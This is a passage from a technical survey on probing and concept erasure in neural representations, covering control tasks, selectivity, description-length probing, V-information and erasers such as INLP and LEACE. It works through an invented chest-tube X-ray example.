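Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy with the same equation. A low loss can come from a large *I*(*T*; *R*) or from a small divergence, and these correspond to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. The equation supports both sides because Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information a layer contains, while Hewitt and Liang ask how much of the probe's success is due to the layer itself. Pimentel and colleagues admit that the answer to their question is disappointing, since a lossless layer contains exactly as much information as the sentence did. They end by asking for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract the information.

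If the probe's loss after erasure is at the baseline, *H*(*T*), the equation implies that *I*(*T*; *R*) equals the divergence, so the information still in the layer is exactly the information that the probe failed to use. The loss is the same whether both quantities are zero or both are 1 bit, as in the layer with four clusters, where no linear probe could detect the tube.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning words is part of learning a language.

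Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions instead. A control function discards part of a representation, for example by replacing a word's vector in context with a fixed vector for that word. The "gain" is the information in the full representation minus the information left after the control function. They measured the gain in eleven languages for BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, using fastText for the fixed vectors. For English part-of-speech tags, the gain was 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag. BERT's vectors contained more information than fastText's in only five of the languages.

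In several of the other languages, the measured gain was negative, which is impossible for the true gain because discarding part of a representation cannot add information. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.36 bits, and the probe on the fixed vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its tag as the fixed vectors do. The probe on BERT's vectors therefore missed at least 0.13 bits, even though it was the best of 50 MLPs trained with randomly chosen settings. This result matters to anyone who relies on a strong probe to certify removal, because the probe missed information even though no eraser or unusual encoding was involved.

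Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent up to irrelevant terms, and that both lead to similar choices of probe. Over more than 10,000 probe settings in their experiments, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. This gives their argument limited support, because correlations this low mean that the two criteria would often prefer different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz consider the agreement strong because accuracy and log loss correlate about as weakly with each other.

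### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are not, because each word has a fixed label and the representation usually reveals the word. To solve the control task, a probe must recognise the word and recall its label. Recall depends only on the probe, but recognition also depends on how easily the probe can read the word's identity from the layer.

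*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) shows how much the first step matters. The paper compares two ordinary probes with a method that trains no separate classifier. This method learns a prefix, a sequence of 200 vectors placed before the text, that leads the language model GPT-2 to output the tag as its next word. The paper tests all three on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values.

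| Probe | Tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control, trained (%) | Selectivity | Tags, untrained (%) | Control, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three probes because it scores 74.48% on random tags. On the untrained network, though, it barely beats the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues point out that control accuracy fell for every probe when they reset the network's weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it should have stayed the same.

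Their conclusion that the prefix is the better probe is less secure. The prefix uses GPT-2's own layers to compute the answer, so resetting the weights disables much of the probe along with the representation. But their objection to control tasks doesn't depend on the prefix, since the two ordinary probes also lost accuracy on the random tags.

Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence to compare ELMo's first and second layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar.

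### Control tasks for X-rays

X-rays have no word types, so the engineer needs something else that recurs and can be assigned a fixed random label, and the obvious choice is the patient. For each patient, the engineer draws "tube" or "no tube" at random, matching the frequency of tubes in the archive, and assigns that label to all of the patient's images.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, did something very similar for another purpose. They took classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone recordings and shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, giving all of one person's records the same new diagnosis. They then split the records so that the same people appeared in both the training and test data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks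 a random patient's record above a random healthy person's, where 0.5 is chance. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUC on shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The classifier trained on the true diagnoses did no better, so it was mostly recognising voices.

Classifiers can also identify patients from other medical recordings. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a classifier learned only to recognise people from their brain waves. When the researchers looked up the diagnosis of each person it named, they identified depression with an AUC of 1.000. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes classifiers that identified every participant correctly from movement data.

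A removal test must keep each patient's images on one side of the split. If the control task gives each patient a fixed random label, no probe can predict the labels of new patients, and every probe scores at chance. Selectivity would then be the tube score minus chance, which is just the leakage. The engineer can run the control task on a second split, with images of every patient on both sides. This measures how well the probe memorises patients, but subtracting the result from a tube score on new patients would mix two different quantities.

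A variable that recurs across patients avoids the conflict. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used one in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the activations at each position in the reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct, and trained linear probes to predict the label. Earlier positions succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the text.

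Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test whether their probes were only detecting position. The origin control gives each position one fixed random label, the same for all questions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the probe can no longer tell which question succeeded. All the states of one question stay on the same side of the split, but the controls still work because the same positions recur in every question. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the mean AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control. The probes therefore detected much more than position. The gap may be somewhat overstated, since the control probes reused the penalty on large weights that had been chosen for the real labels.

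In an X-ray archive, the machine that took the image can be used in place of position. The engineer shuffles the tube labels among images from the same machine, separately within the training and test data, so the proportion of each machine's images labelled as having a tube stays the same in each set. A probe that only recognises machines will do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. A probe that does better on the real labels has found information about the tube beyond what can be predicted from the machine.

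If the archive doesn't record the machine, the engineer can group the images by appearance and draw one random label per group. The grouping should come from a separate network, because groups based on the layer under test would change when the eraser changes that layer. There should also be many groups. With four groups and a fair coin, two of the sixteen possible outcomes give every image the same label, and others may happen to match the real tube labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the control task ten times and averages the results to reduce the effect of such chance results. It also adapts selectivity to properties measured on a scale, which would suit an artifact such as the strength of a colour tint. Selectivity is then 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error on the real task to its error on the control task. For example, an error of 2 on the real task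 and 8 on the control task gives 0.75.

### An untrained network as a second baseline

A second way to put a probe's score in context is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Its score there reflects what is easy to read from the input after it passes through untrained layers. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. With an MLP probe, the untrained network scored slightly higher, 97.1% against 97.0%.

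The MLP probe's selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo's second layer and only 1.6 on the untrained network, although the second layer seems to add nothing about parts of speech when judged by accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang therefore think that probes on the untrained network relied on recognising words. They recommend using selectivity alongside the random-network baseline.

In a removal test, a probe's accuracy on an untrained network helps with interpretation but is the wrong target. Suppose an MLP detects tubes with 70% accuracy from an untrained X-ray network, where the majority baseline is 52%. If an MLP also scores 70% on the erased layer of the trained network, the eraser may have removed whatever training added, but the tube is still detectable. An engineer who claims it is gone has to compare the score with 52%.

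### Before and after erasure

Because control accuracy depends on the representation, an eraser can change selectivity without removing the artifact. The figures below are invented, with a 50% baseline and a control task based on groups of images so that both tasks can use the same split of patients.

| Layer | Tube (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 95 | 85 | 10 | 45 |
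| After eraser A | 70 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| After eraser B | 70 | 75 | −5 | 20 |

Eraser A damaged the information about groups more than the information about tubes, so selectivity rose. Eraser B damaged the tube information more, and selectivity fell below zero. Someone who took low selectivity as a sign of removal would approve eraser B, even though the tube is equally detectable after either eraser, so a removal claim has to be based on the leakage.

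Selectivity is more useful once a probe has found the tube. If a probe that does badly on random labels detects the tube in new patients, the layer must store it in a simple form. If that probe is linear, the eraser has probably missed a direction, and a better linear eraser may be enough. If only a large MLP with 95% control accuracy detects the tube, the layer may store it nonlinearly, and projecting out more directions may not help. The control score doesn't invalidate the finding in either case, because memorised labels don't help with new patients.

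The control task helps much less when a selective probe scores at chance, because selective probes are usually weaker. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency task, weight decay raised the MLP's selectivity by 6.9 points but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. If only a faint trace of the artifact survives erasure, a drop that size may be enough to hide it.

Researchers use low selectivity as evidence that information is absent. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and its probes tried to predict the right answer, A to D, from the activations. For the control, the researchers gave each of the 191 questions a random letter. At one position in the model, selectivity was always under 10%, which they take as consistent with the position carrying no information specific to the answer. But selectivity could also be low because the probes couldn't read information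 that was there. The control couldn't show how capable the probes were unless material from the same question appeared in both training and test data, because otherwise the random letters for the test questions were unpredictable.

A linear probe can fail even when linear information remains. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes on small sequence models, projected out the direction each probe had found, and then trained new linear probes. In a model that tracks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the projection and 0.988 after retraining. Jiang illustrates this with a layer that stores the same yes-or-no value in two units. The first probe reads one unit, the projection deletes it, and the new probe reads the other. Jiang then removed directions one after another until linear probes reached chance, but says that nonlinear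 information remains an open problem.

A probe at chance on the artifact is more reassuring if it does well on the control task, because that shows its training worked and it had enough capacity to learn something complicated from the erased layer. High control accuracy therefore counts in a probe's favor when testing removal, whereas Hewitt and Liang count it against a probe. But it is still weak evidence that the artifact is gone. If we add one unit per patient to the layer with four clusters, equal to 1 for that patient's images and 0 for everyone else's, a linear probe can learn any random label per patient without a mistake. On the tube labels of new patients, it still can't beat the baseline's log loss of 1 bit, while the MLP with two hidden units identifies every tube.

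## Does measuring description length avoid the choice of probe size?

Hewitt and Liang controlled a probe's capacity by hand, trying smaller hidden layers and other constraints to raise selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed codelength, a measure that already takes capacity into account. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or thousands of examples to do well has a long codelength even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov conclude that researchers who use codelength don't have to search for the right probe settings.

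### Labels as a message

Suppose two radiologists have the representations of the same 10,000 X-rays, but only one of them knows which images show a tube. She wants to send her colleague the labels in as few bits as possible. If half the images show a tube, sending the labels without a probe takes one bit per image, or 10,000 bits. If they both had the same trained probe, she could use fewer. Each label would then take −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the true label. A label given a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits, and one given 10% takes 3.3 bits. The total is the probe's log loss summed over all the images.

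However, her colleague doesn't have the probe, and she trained it on labels he hasn't received yet. If the bits used to send the probe didn't count, she could train one that had memorised all 10,000 labels and send nothing else. The codelength therefore has to include the bits needed to get the probe to him. Voita and Titov give two ways to count them.

The variational code sends the weights themselves. The radiologists agree beforehand on an architecture and on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights that they fix before training. Training then produces another distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that the probe needs to know precisely and wide for the others. The codelength is

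$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid r_i),$$

where *θ* is one setting of the weights, *tᵢ* the label of image *i* and *rᵢ* its representation. The KL term is the number of bits for the weights, and the sum is the number of bits for the labels. To see how the price of a weight works, take a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. If the standard deviation can be 0.5, it costs 1.2 bits. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior costs nothing, and the probe can do without it. Training minimises the whole sum, so a weight is worth keeping only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

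The online code never sends the weights. The radiologists agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. She sends the first block of labels at the plain rate. Both of them then train a probe on those labels and get identical weights, which she uses to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until he has all the labels. If the blocks end at *n*₁ < *n*₂ < … < *n_S* = *n* and there are *K* possible labels, the codelength is

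$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(t_i\mid r_i),$$

where *θⱼ* are the weights after training on the first *nⱼ* labels. A complicated probe lengthens this code because it predicts badly until it has seen enough data. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, the first with 0.1% of the data and the last ending at 100%. The online code is the easier of the two to implement, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

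### The chest tube in bits

Suppose the radiologists encode 10,000 balanced labels with the online code, in blocks that end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They do this first with the original representations and then with the projected ones. The losses below are invented.

| Labels | Probe trained on | MLP before erasure | MLP after projection | Linear probe after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
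| 101–1,000 | 100 labels | 900 × 0.40 = 360 | 900 × 1.00 = 900 | 900 × 1.02 = 918 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,000 labels | 9,000 × 0.10 = 900 | 9,000 × 0.70 = 6,300 | 9,000 × 1.00 = 9,000 |
| Total bits | | 1,360 | 7,300 | 10,018 |

Before erasure, the MLP compresses the labels to about a seventh of their plain length. After projection, the linear probe's code is 18 bits longer than the plain code because the probe trained on 100 images overfitted slightly. The MLP's code is still 2,700 bits shorter than the plain code, so the projection did not remove all information about the tube.

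A saving this large is very unlikely to be luck. If the labels were independent fair coin tosses, unrelated to the representations, all 2ⁿ sequences of labels would be equally likely. At most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them can have a code of *n* − *k* bits or fewer, because there aren't enough short codewords for more. The chance of saving *k* bits or more is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million. This bound requires independent labels, and the labels in an archive with several images per patient aren't independent. The engineer can at least keep all of a patient's images in one block, so that recognising a patient doesn't shorten the code.

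A probe whose code fails to compress puts no upper bound on the mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*).

### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. A code that gave every tag the same probability would have taken about 5,100 kbits (thousands of bits). Each pair below gives the figure for the real tags first, then the figure for the control task's random tags.

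| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take over 60% more bits to encode because they need a larger probe. The variational code prunes the probe during training, and the probe for the real tags ended with 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers, while the one for the random tags ended with 214 and 137. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten sizes of MLP. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of them, and higher on the real tags only for the two probes with 50 hidden units. The code for the real tags was shorter for all ten.

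Codelength also ranked ELMo's layers more consistently than accuracy did. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the more accurate layer changed with the seed. The codelengths of the two layers differed clearly for all five seeds.

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embedding layer were random. On part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, the accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the online code was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 for the random one. The difference was larger for labelling phrases by type (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), at 570 against 1,081 kbits. The trained network had the shorter code on nearly all of the seven tasks they tried. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two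 expressions refer to the same thing), where the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8, although the online code was 10 kbits shorter for the trained one.

Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong at the embedding layer. That is fair for their purpose, which is to find out whether a representation is organised around grammar, but not for finding out whether information is present. At that layer, each word has the same vector in every sentence. The vector is enough to determine a word's random tag, but the real tag of a word like "run" also depends on the sentence, so it is not surprising that probes could predict the random tags more accurately. An engineer who ranked erased layers by codelength, treating a longer code as a sign of cleaner erasure, would rank the random tags as better hidden than the real ones, although a probe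 gets 96.3% of the random tags right.

### What the radiologists still have to agree on

Both codes require agreeing on the probe's architecture first, so measuring description length does not avoid the choice of probe size. The choice matters more when the labels are harder for a probe to learn. At ELMo's embedding layer, the online codelength for the real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kbits across all ten probe settings. For the random tags it ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, and grew as the hidden layers got smaller. What remains of an artifact after erasure is probably more like the random tags, because the eraser has already removed the part that is easy to read. Codelengths in a removal test may therefore vary much more with probe size than Voita and Titov found for real tags.

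Their ten settings were also all MLPs with one or two hidden layers, so the stability test did not compare different kinds of probe. In the chest-tube example, changing from a linear probe to an MLP shortens the code from 10,018 bits to 7,300 and reverses the conclusion. In the layer with four clusters, no linear probe can average less than 1 bit per label, however many images the radiologists provide.

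Trying many probe sizes adds little to a codelength. Suppose the sender trains 16 probes on the same blocks and uses whichever gives the shortest code. She has to tell her colleague which one she used, and that takes 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16. In the example, choosing between the linear probe and the MLP adds 1 bit to the 7,300. Picking the best of 16 probes by accuracy on the test data inflates the score by an unknown amount, whereas with a codelength the engineer can add the correction. This largely answers the worry about probe size, but the engineer still has to decide which probes to try, and trying 16 MLPs does not show what a different kind of classifier would find.

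Different kinds of probe can give noticeably different results after a strong eraser. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an experiment that erased the dialect of tweets from representations used to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. Against a majority baseline of 50.1%, a four-layer MLP scored 52.9%, an RBF-kernel classifier 56.0% and k-nearest neighbours 57.3%. On a similar dataset for sentiment, with a baseline of 63.1%, the MLP scored 64.1% and k-nearest neighbours 62.4%, so neither kind of probe was stronger on both datasets. These are accuracies rather than description lengths, but a code built on the MLP alone would miss the same information the MLP misses.

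### Accuracy against complexity

The variational code also requires researchers to agree on a prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the result will always depend on that choice. Even for linear probes, a researcher can choose a prior that gives some probes short codes and others long ones, in ways that don't match anyone's idea of complexity. Pimentel had argued earlier that year for always using the most accurate probe, but *Pareto Probing* accepts that accuracy alone tells us about the sentence and not the representation.

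Choosing a probe only for its simplicity doesn't work either. In one experiment, linear probes received a representation with one unit per word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the word in question and 0 for all others. This representation contains only the word's identity. Among probes held to a low complexity, it did better than BERT at part-of-speech tagging, because a very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity.

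Their alternative is to report both accuracy and complexity. They train many probes of differing complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through these probes is the Pareto frontier. For linear probes, complexity can be the rank of the weight matrix or the nuclear norm, a smoother relative of the rank. For any kind of probe, researchers can instead train it on shuffled labels and use its accuracy on that training data, which shows how much it can memorise. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, condenses the plot into one number once the researcher sets an upper limit on complexity. The paper recommends against reporting that number without the curve.

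On part-of-speech tagging and on labelling the grammatical relation between two words, fastText's fixed vectors seemed to encode more than BERT did. The researchers attribute this to the tasks being too easy. When the probe had to predict the whole grammatical structure of a sentence, BERT had a wide lead.

For a removal test, the useful part is the shape of the curve. Here is an invented case in which the baseline is 50%:

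| Probe | Accuracy on shuffled training labels (%) | Tube, before erasure (%) | Tube, eraser A (%) | Tube, eraser B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 | 94 | 50 | 58 |
| Small MLP | 70 | 95 | 52 | 58 |
| Large MLP | 99 | 95 | 81 | 59 |

Eraser A makes the tube harder to detect without removing it, since accuracy recovers as the probe grows. Eraser B leaves a faint trace that every probe can detect, and more complex probes are barely more accurate. An engineer who used only a linear probe would prefer A. The curve of accuracy against probe complexity corrects that preference, but it ends at the most complex probe trained, and A's accuracy might still be rising there.

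### How many labels to send

Codelength also depends on the number of labels, *n*. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. Ordinary test loss is one point on this curve, and the codelength is the area under the curve from zero to *n*. If the curves of two representations cross, which one has the shorter code can change as *n* grows.

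In the paper, the ELMo layer with the shortest code for part-of-speech tags changed with the number of labels. With 461 labels, the embedding layer had the shortest code, at 885 against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649 against 92,403 for the embedding layer. The best representation for images of handwritten digits also changed. With 60 labels, it came from a network trained to compress the digits themselves, and with 31,936 labels, it came from a network trained on photographs of objects.

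The chest-tube example has the same problem. If the radiologists stopped after 1,000 labels, the MLP's code after projection would be exactly 1,000 bits, and they would conclude that the projection had removed the tube. The leakage shows up only in the last block. Hand-labelled test sets are often small, like the 300 pneumothorax images with drains that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues collected, so an engineer may well have too few labels to detect a nonlinear trace.

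Whitney and colleagues also give a theoretical example that applies to erasers. Suppose eraser A leaves one unit that correctly indicates whether an image has a tube 90% of the time. Eraser B leaves 100 units, each 0 or 1, and an image has a tube exactly when an odd number of units in some fixed but unknown subset equal 1. With A, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode from early on. With B, a probe that solves linear equations learns nothing useful until it has about 100 examples, after which it is always right. On 100 labels, A's code is about 47 bits and B's is about 100, so B looks cleaner. On 10,000 labels, A's code is about 4,700 bits and B's is still about 100, so A looks cleaner. The order changes after a little more than 200 labels.

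Their remedy is to fix the loss instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance *ε* and measures what it takes to train a probe that reaches it. The surplus description length adds up only the loss above the tolerance:

$$\text{SDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max(0,\;L_i-\varepsilon),$$

where *Lᵢ* is the expected loss of a probe trained on *i* labels. A simpler measure, the *ε* sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which the probe gets its loss down to *ε*. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the MLP in the chest-tube example reaches it before erasure with at most 100 labels, and the surplus is about 50 bits. After projection, the probe trained on 1,000 labels is still at 0.70. The sample complexity is therefore more than 1,000, and the surplus is more than 50 + 450 + 1,800 = 2,300 bits. The "more than" is an advantage over codelength, because it tells the reader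 that the data ran out before the probe succeeded.

For a removal claim, the tolerance should be just below the baseline loss. The sample complexity is then the number of labelled X-rays at which the tube first becomes detectable. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both their measures still depend on the probe's architecture and training settings. They suggest that future work combine several training algorithms, for example by switching between models as the data grows.

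### Codelengths in erasure papers

Several papers that propose erasers report codelengths. FaRM, an eraser that trains a neural network to transform the representations, comes from Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*. They treat a longer code for the erased attribute as a better result, and a shorter one as better for the task the network should still do. (FaRM also maximises a number of bits during training, as does the later KRaM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced. Those bits measure how much space the representations take up, and have nothing to do with sending labels.)

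The paper's clearest result concerns gender in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. An MLP probe predicted the gender label of words with 100% accuracy before erasure. Its accuracy fell to 86.3% after INLP, an eraser that repeatedly projects out the directions a linear classifier finds, and to 53.9% after FaRM. On the paper's scale, codelength was 0.1 before erasure, 8.6 after INLP and 24.6 after FaRM, so the two measures agree in this case.

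They agree less well where the differences between erasers are small. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi compared FaRM with an older eraser, AdS, which trains a network against an opponent trained to recover the attribute. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), which introduced AdS, also uses the online code. In the table, leakage is the probe's F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) minus the majority baseline.

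| Erased attribute | Leakage, AdS | Leakage, FaRM | Codelength, AdS | Codelength, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tweets (sentiment task) | 5.2 | 0.2 | 290.6 | 296.5 |
| Race, tweets (mention task) | 21.7 | 0.3 | 270.3 | 324.8 |
| Gender, PAN16 tweets | 4.9 | 0.0 | 313.9 | 312.4 |
| Age, PAN16 tweets | 1.1 | 0.0 | 315.1 | 312.6 |
| Gender, biographies | 3.1 | 7.4 | 449.5 | 460.3 |

In the last three rows, the two measures favor different erasers. The gaps in codelength on PAN16 are under 1% and could be noise. For the biographies, FaRM has the longer code and more than twice the leakage. The measures may disagree because the F1 score depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls, while the code also grows when a probe is overconfident or slow to learn. An engineer who wants to know whether gender is still in the representation should give the leakage more weight, because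 gender can still be present when a probe is slow to learn it.

The biographies also show that a codelength can easily make an eraser look more effective than it is. In the original BERT network, the codelength for gender was 27.6. Fine-tuning to predict a person's profession, with no eraser, raised it to 448.9, and FaRM raised it only to 460.3, so almost all of the increase came from fine-tuning. Neither of these comparisons includes the codelength of a predictor that ignores the representation, which would have shown how much compression remained after erasure.

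More recent work still uses description length. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes an eraser that learns which directions to project out, and it also counts a longer code after erasure as a better result. Outside erasure, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025; accepted by a journal in March 2026) uses the online code to judge methods that highlight the words behind a language model's answer. A probe receives the scores of the most strongly highlighted words and predicts whether the model answered from the text it was given or from memory. The paper reports the codelength alongside an estimate of mutual information, which it describes as prone to overfitting because it doesn't limit complexity. It also divides the codelength by the number of examples, and erasure papers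 could do the same. In the chest-tube example, the MLP's code after projection would become 0.73 bits per label, compared with a baseline of 1.

A long code shows that the probes tried could not efficiently learn to find the artifact from the labels available. The artifact may be absent, but there are other possible reasons. A footnote in *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced that eraser, points out that a representation could contain a concept in encrypted form. Whitney and colleagues similarly note that an intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan whether or not anyone can decrypt it. If a layer encrypted the artifact, every practical probe would need the full 10,000 bits, even though the representation determines every label. Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt information about chest tubes, but a less extreme version of the problem is realistic. If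 an engineer fine-tunes the layers after the eraser on 100,000 X-rays, those layers train on a hundred times as many images as the probe in the example did, and may learn to read a trace that the probe needed too many bits to learn.

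## What does it mean to guard a representation against a family of probes?

A codelength depends on how many labels the radiologists send as well as on which probes they try. Most researchers who design erasers use a definition that doesn't depend on the number of labels. They fix a probe family and ask how well its best probe could do if an engineer had unlimited images to find it with. If even that probe can't beat the baseline by more than a stated amount, they call the artifact guarded against the family.

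### Information for a limited predictor

Mutual information measures how much the best possible predictor gains from a representation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces that predictor with the best one from a restricted set *V*, called a predictive family. *V* could contain all linear probes, or all MLPs of a given size. The only condition is that it must include predictors that ignore the representation and give the same probabilities for every image. A linear probe does this when its weights are zero.

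For a tube label *T* and a representation *R*, they define two quantities:

$$H_V(T)=\inf_{q\in V}\mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 q(T)],\qquad H_V(T\mid R)=\inf_{q\in V}\mathbb{E}\,[-\log_2 q(T\mid R)].$$

*H_V*(*T*) is the lowest log loss that the family can approach without the representation, which is the baseline. *H_V*(*T* | *R*) is the lowest it can approach with the representation. The difference is the V-information:

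$$I_V(R\to T)=H_V(T)-H_V(T\mid R).$$

If *V* contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If *V* contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information equals *R*² times the variance of the target, so Steier's ridge scores were V-information on another scale. Adding probes to a family never lowers V-information, provided the original family can express every constant prediction, because the baseline stays the same and there are more probes to choose from. In the layer with four clusters, V-information about the tube is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit, the maximum, for MLPs.

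V-information, unlike mutual information, is asymmetric. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that predicting *T* from *R* and predicting *R* from *T* can give different values. Xu and colleagues give the example of cryptographic one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A removal test needs only the V-information from the representation to the artifact.

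### Stating the family and the tolerance

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* builds its definition of erasure on this quantity. An eraser *h* ε-guards the representation against the tube, with respect to the family *V*, if

$$I_V(h(R)\to T)<\varepsilon.$$

In the invented chest-tube example, the log loss after projection was 1.00 bits for the linear probe and 0.70 bits for the MLP, against a baseline of 1 bit. The claim that the tube is gone is too vague to check against these numbers, but they are consistent with the claim that the projection 0.01-guards the tube against linear probes. The claim that it 0.25-guards the tube against MLPs of this size is false, because one such MLP had a loss 0.30 bits below the baseline. Confirming a claim about MLPs is harder than refuting it, because a trained probe can fail to extract information that another probe in its family could extract,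 as the best of 50 MLPs did on Turkish.

The definition also depends on the population of images it averages over. An eraser that guards the tube on X-rays from one hospital may fail at another where the drains look different. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) note a similar limitation in *Null It Out*, where their eraser assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the data in use.

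### Deleting one classifier after another

That eraser is INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the artifact.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions to which its score doesn't respond. For a yes-or-no artifact, this deletes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier beats the majority baseline.

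Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors to remove gender. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% and an RBF-kernel classifier scored at chance, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The *Obliviator* experiment had the opposite result, with a kernel classifier detecting what MLPs had missed, so testing with one family can't replace testing with the other.

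INLP often removes far more dimensions than it needs to. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT where the concept to remove was part of speech, with 18 possible tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still beat the majority baseline. The LEACE eraser removed 17 dimensions.

A four-point example from the same paper illustrates the difference. Suppose the first unit has nothing to do with the tube, and the second equals the first plus 1 if the image has a tube and the first minus 1 if it doesn't. The table adds INLP to the paper's comparison.

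| Image | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Delete the mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
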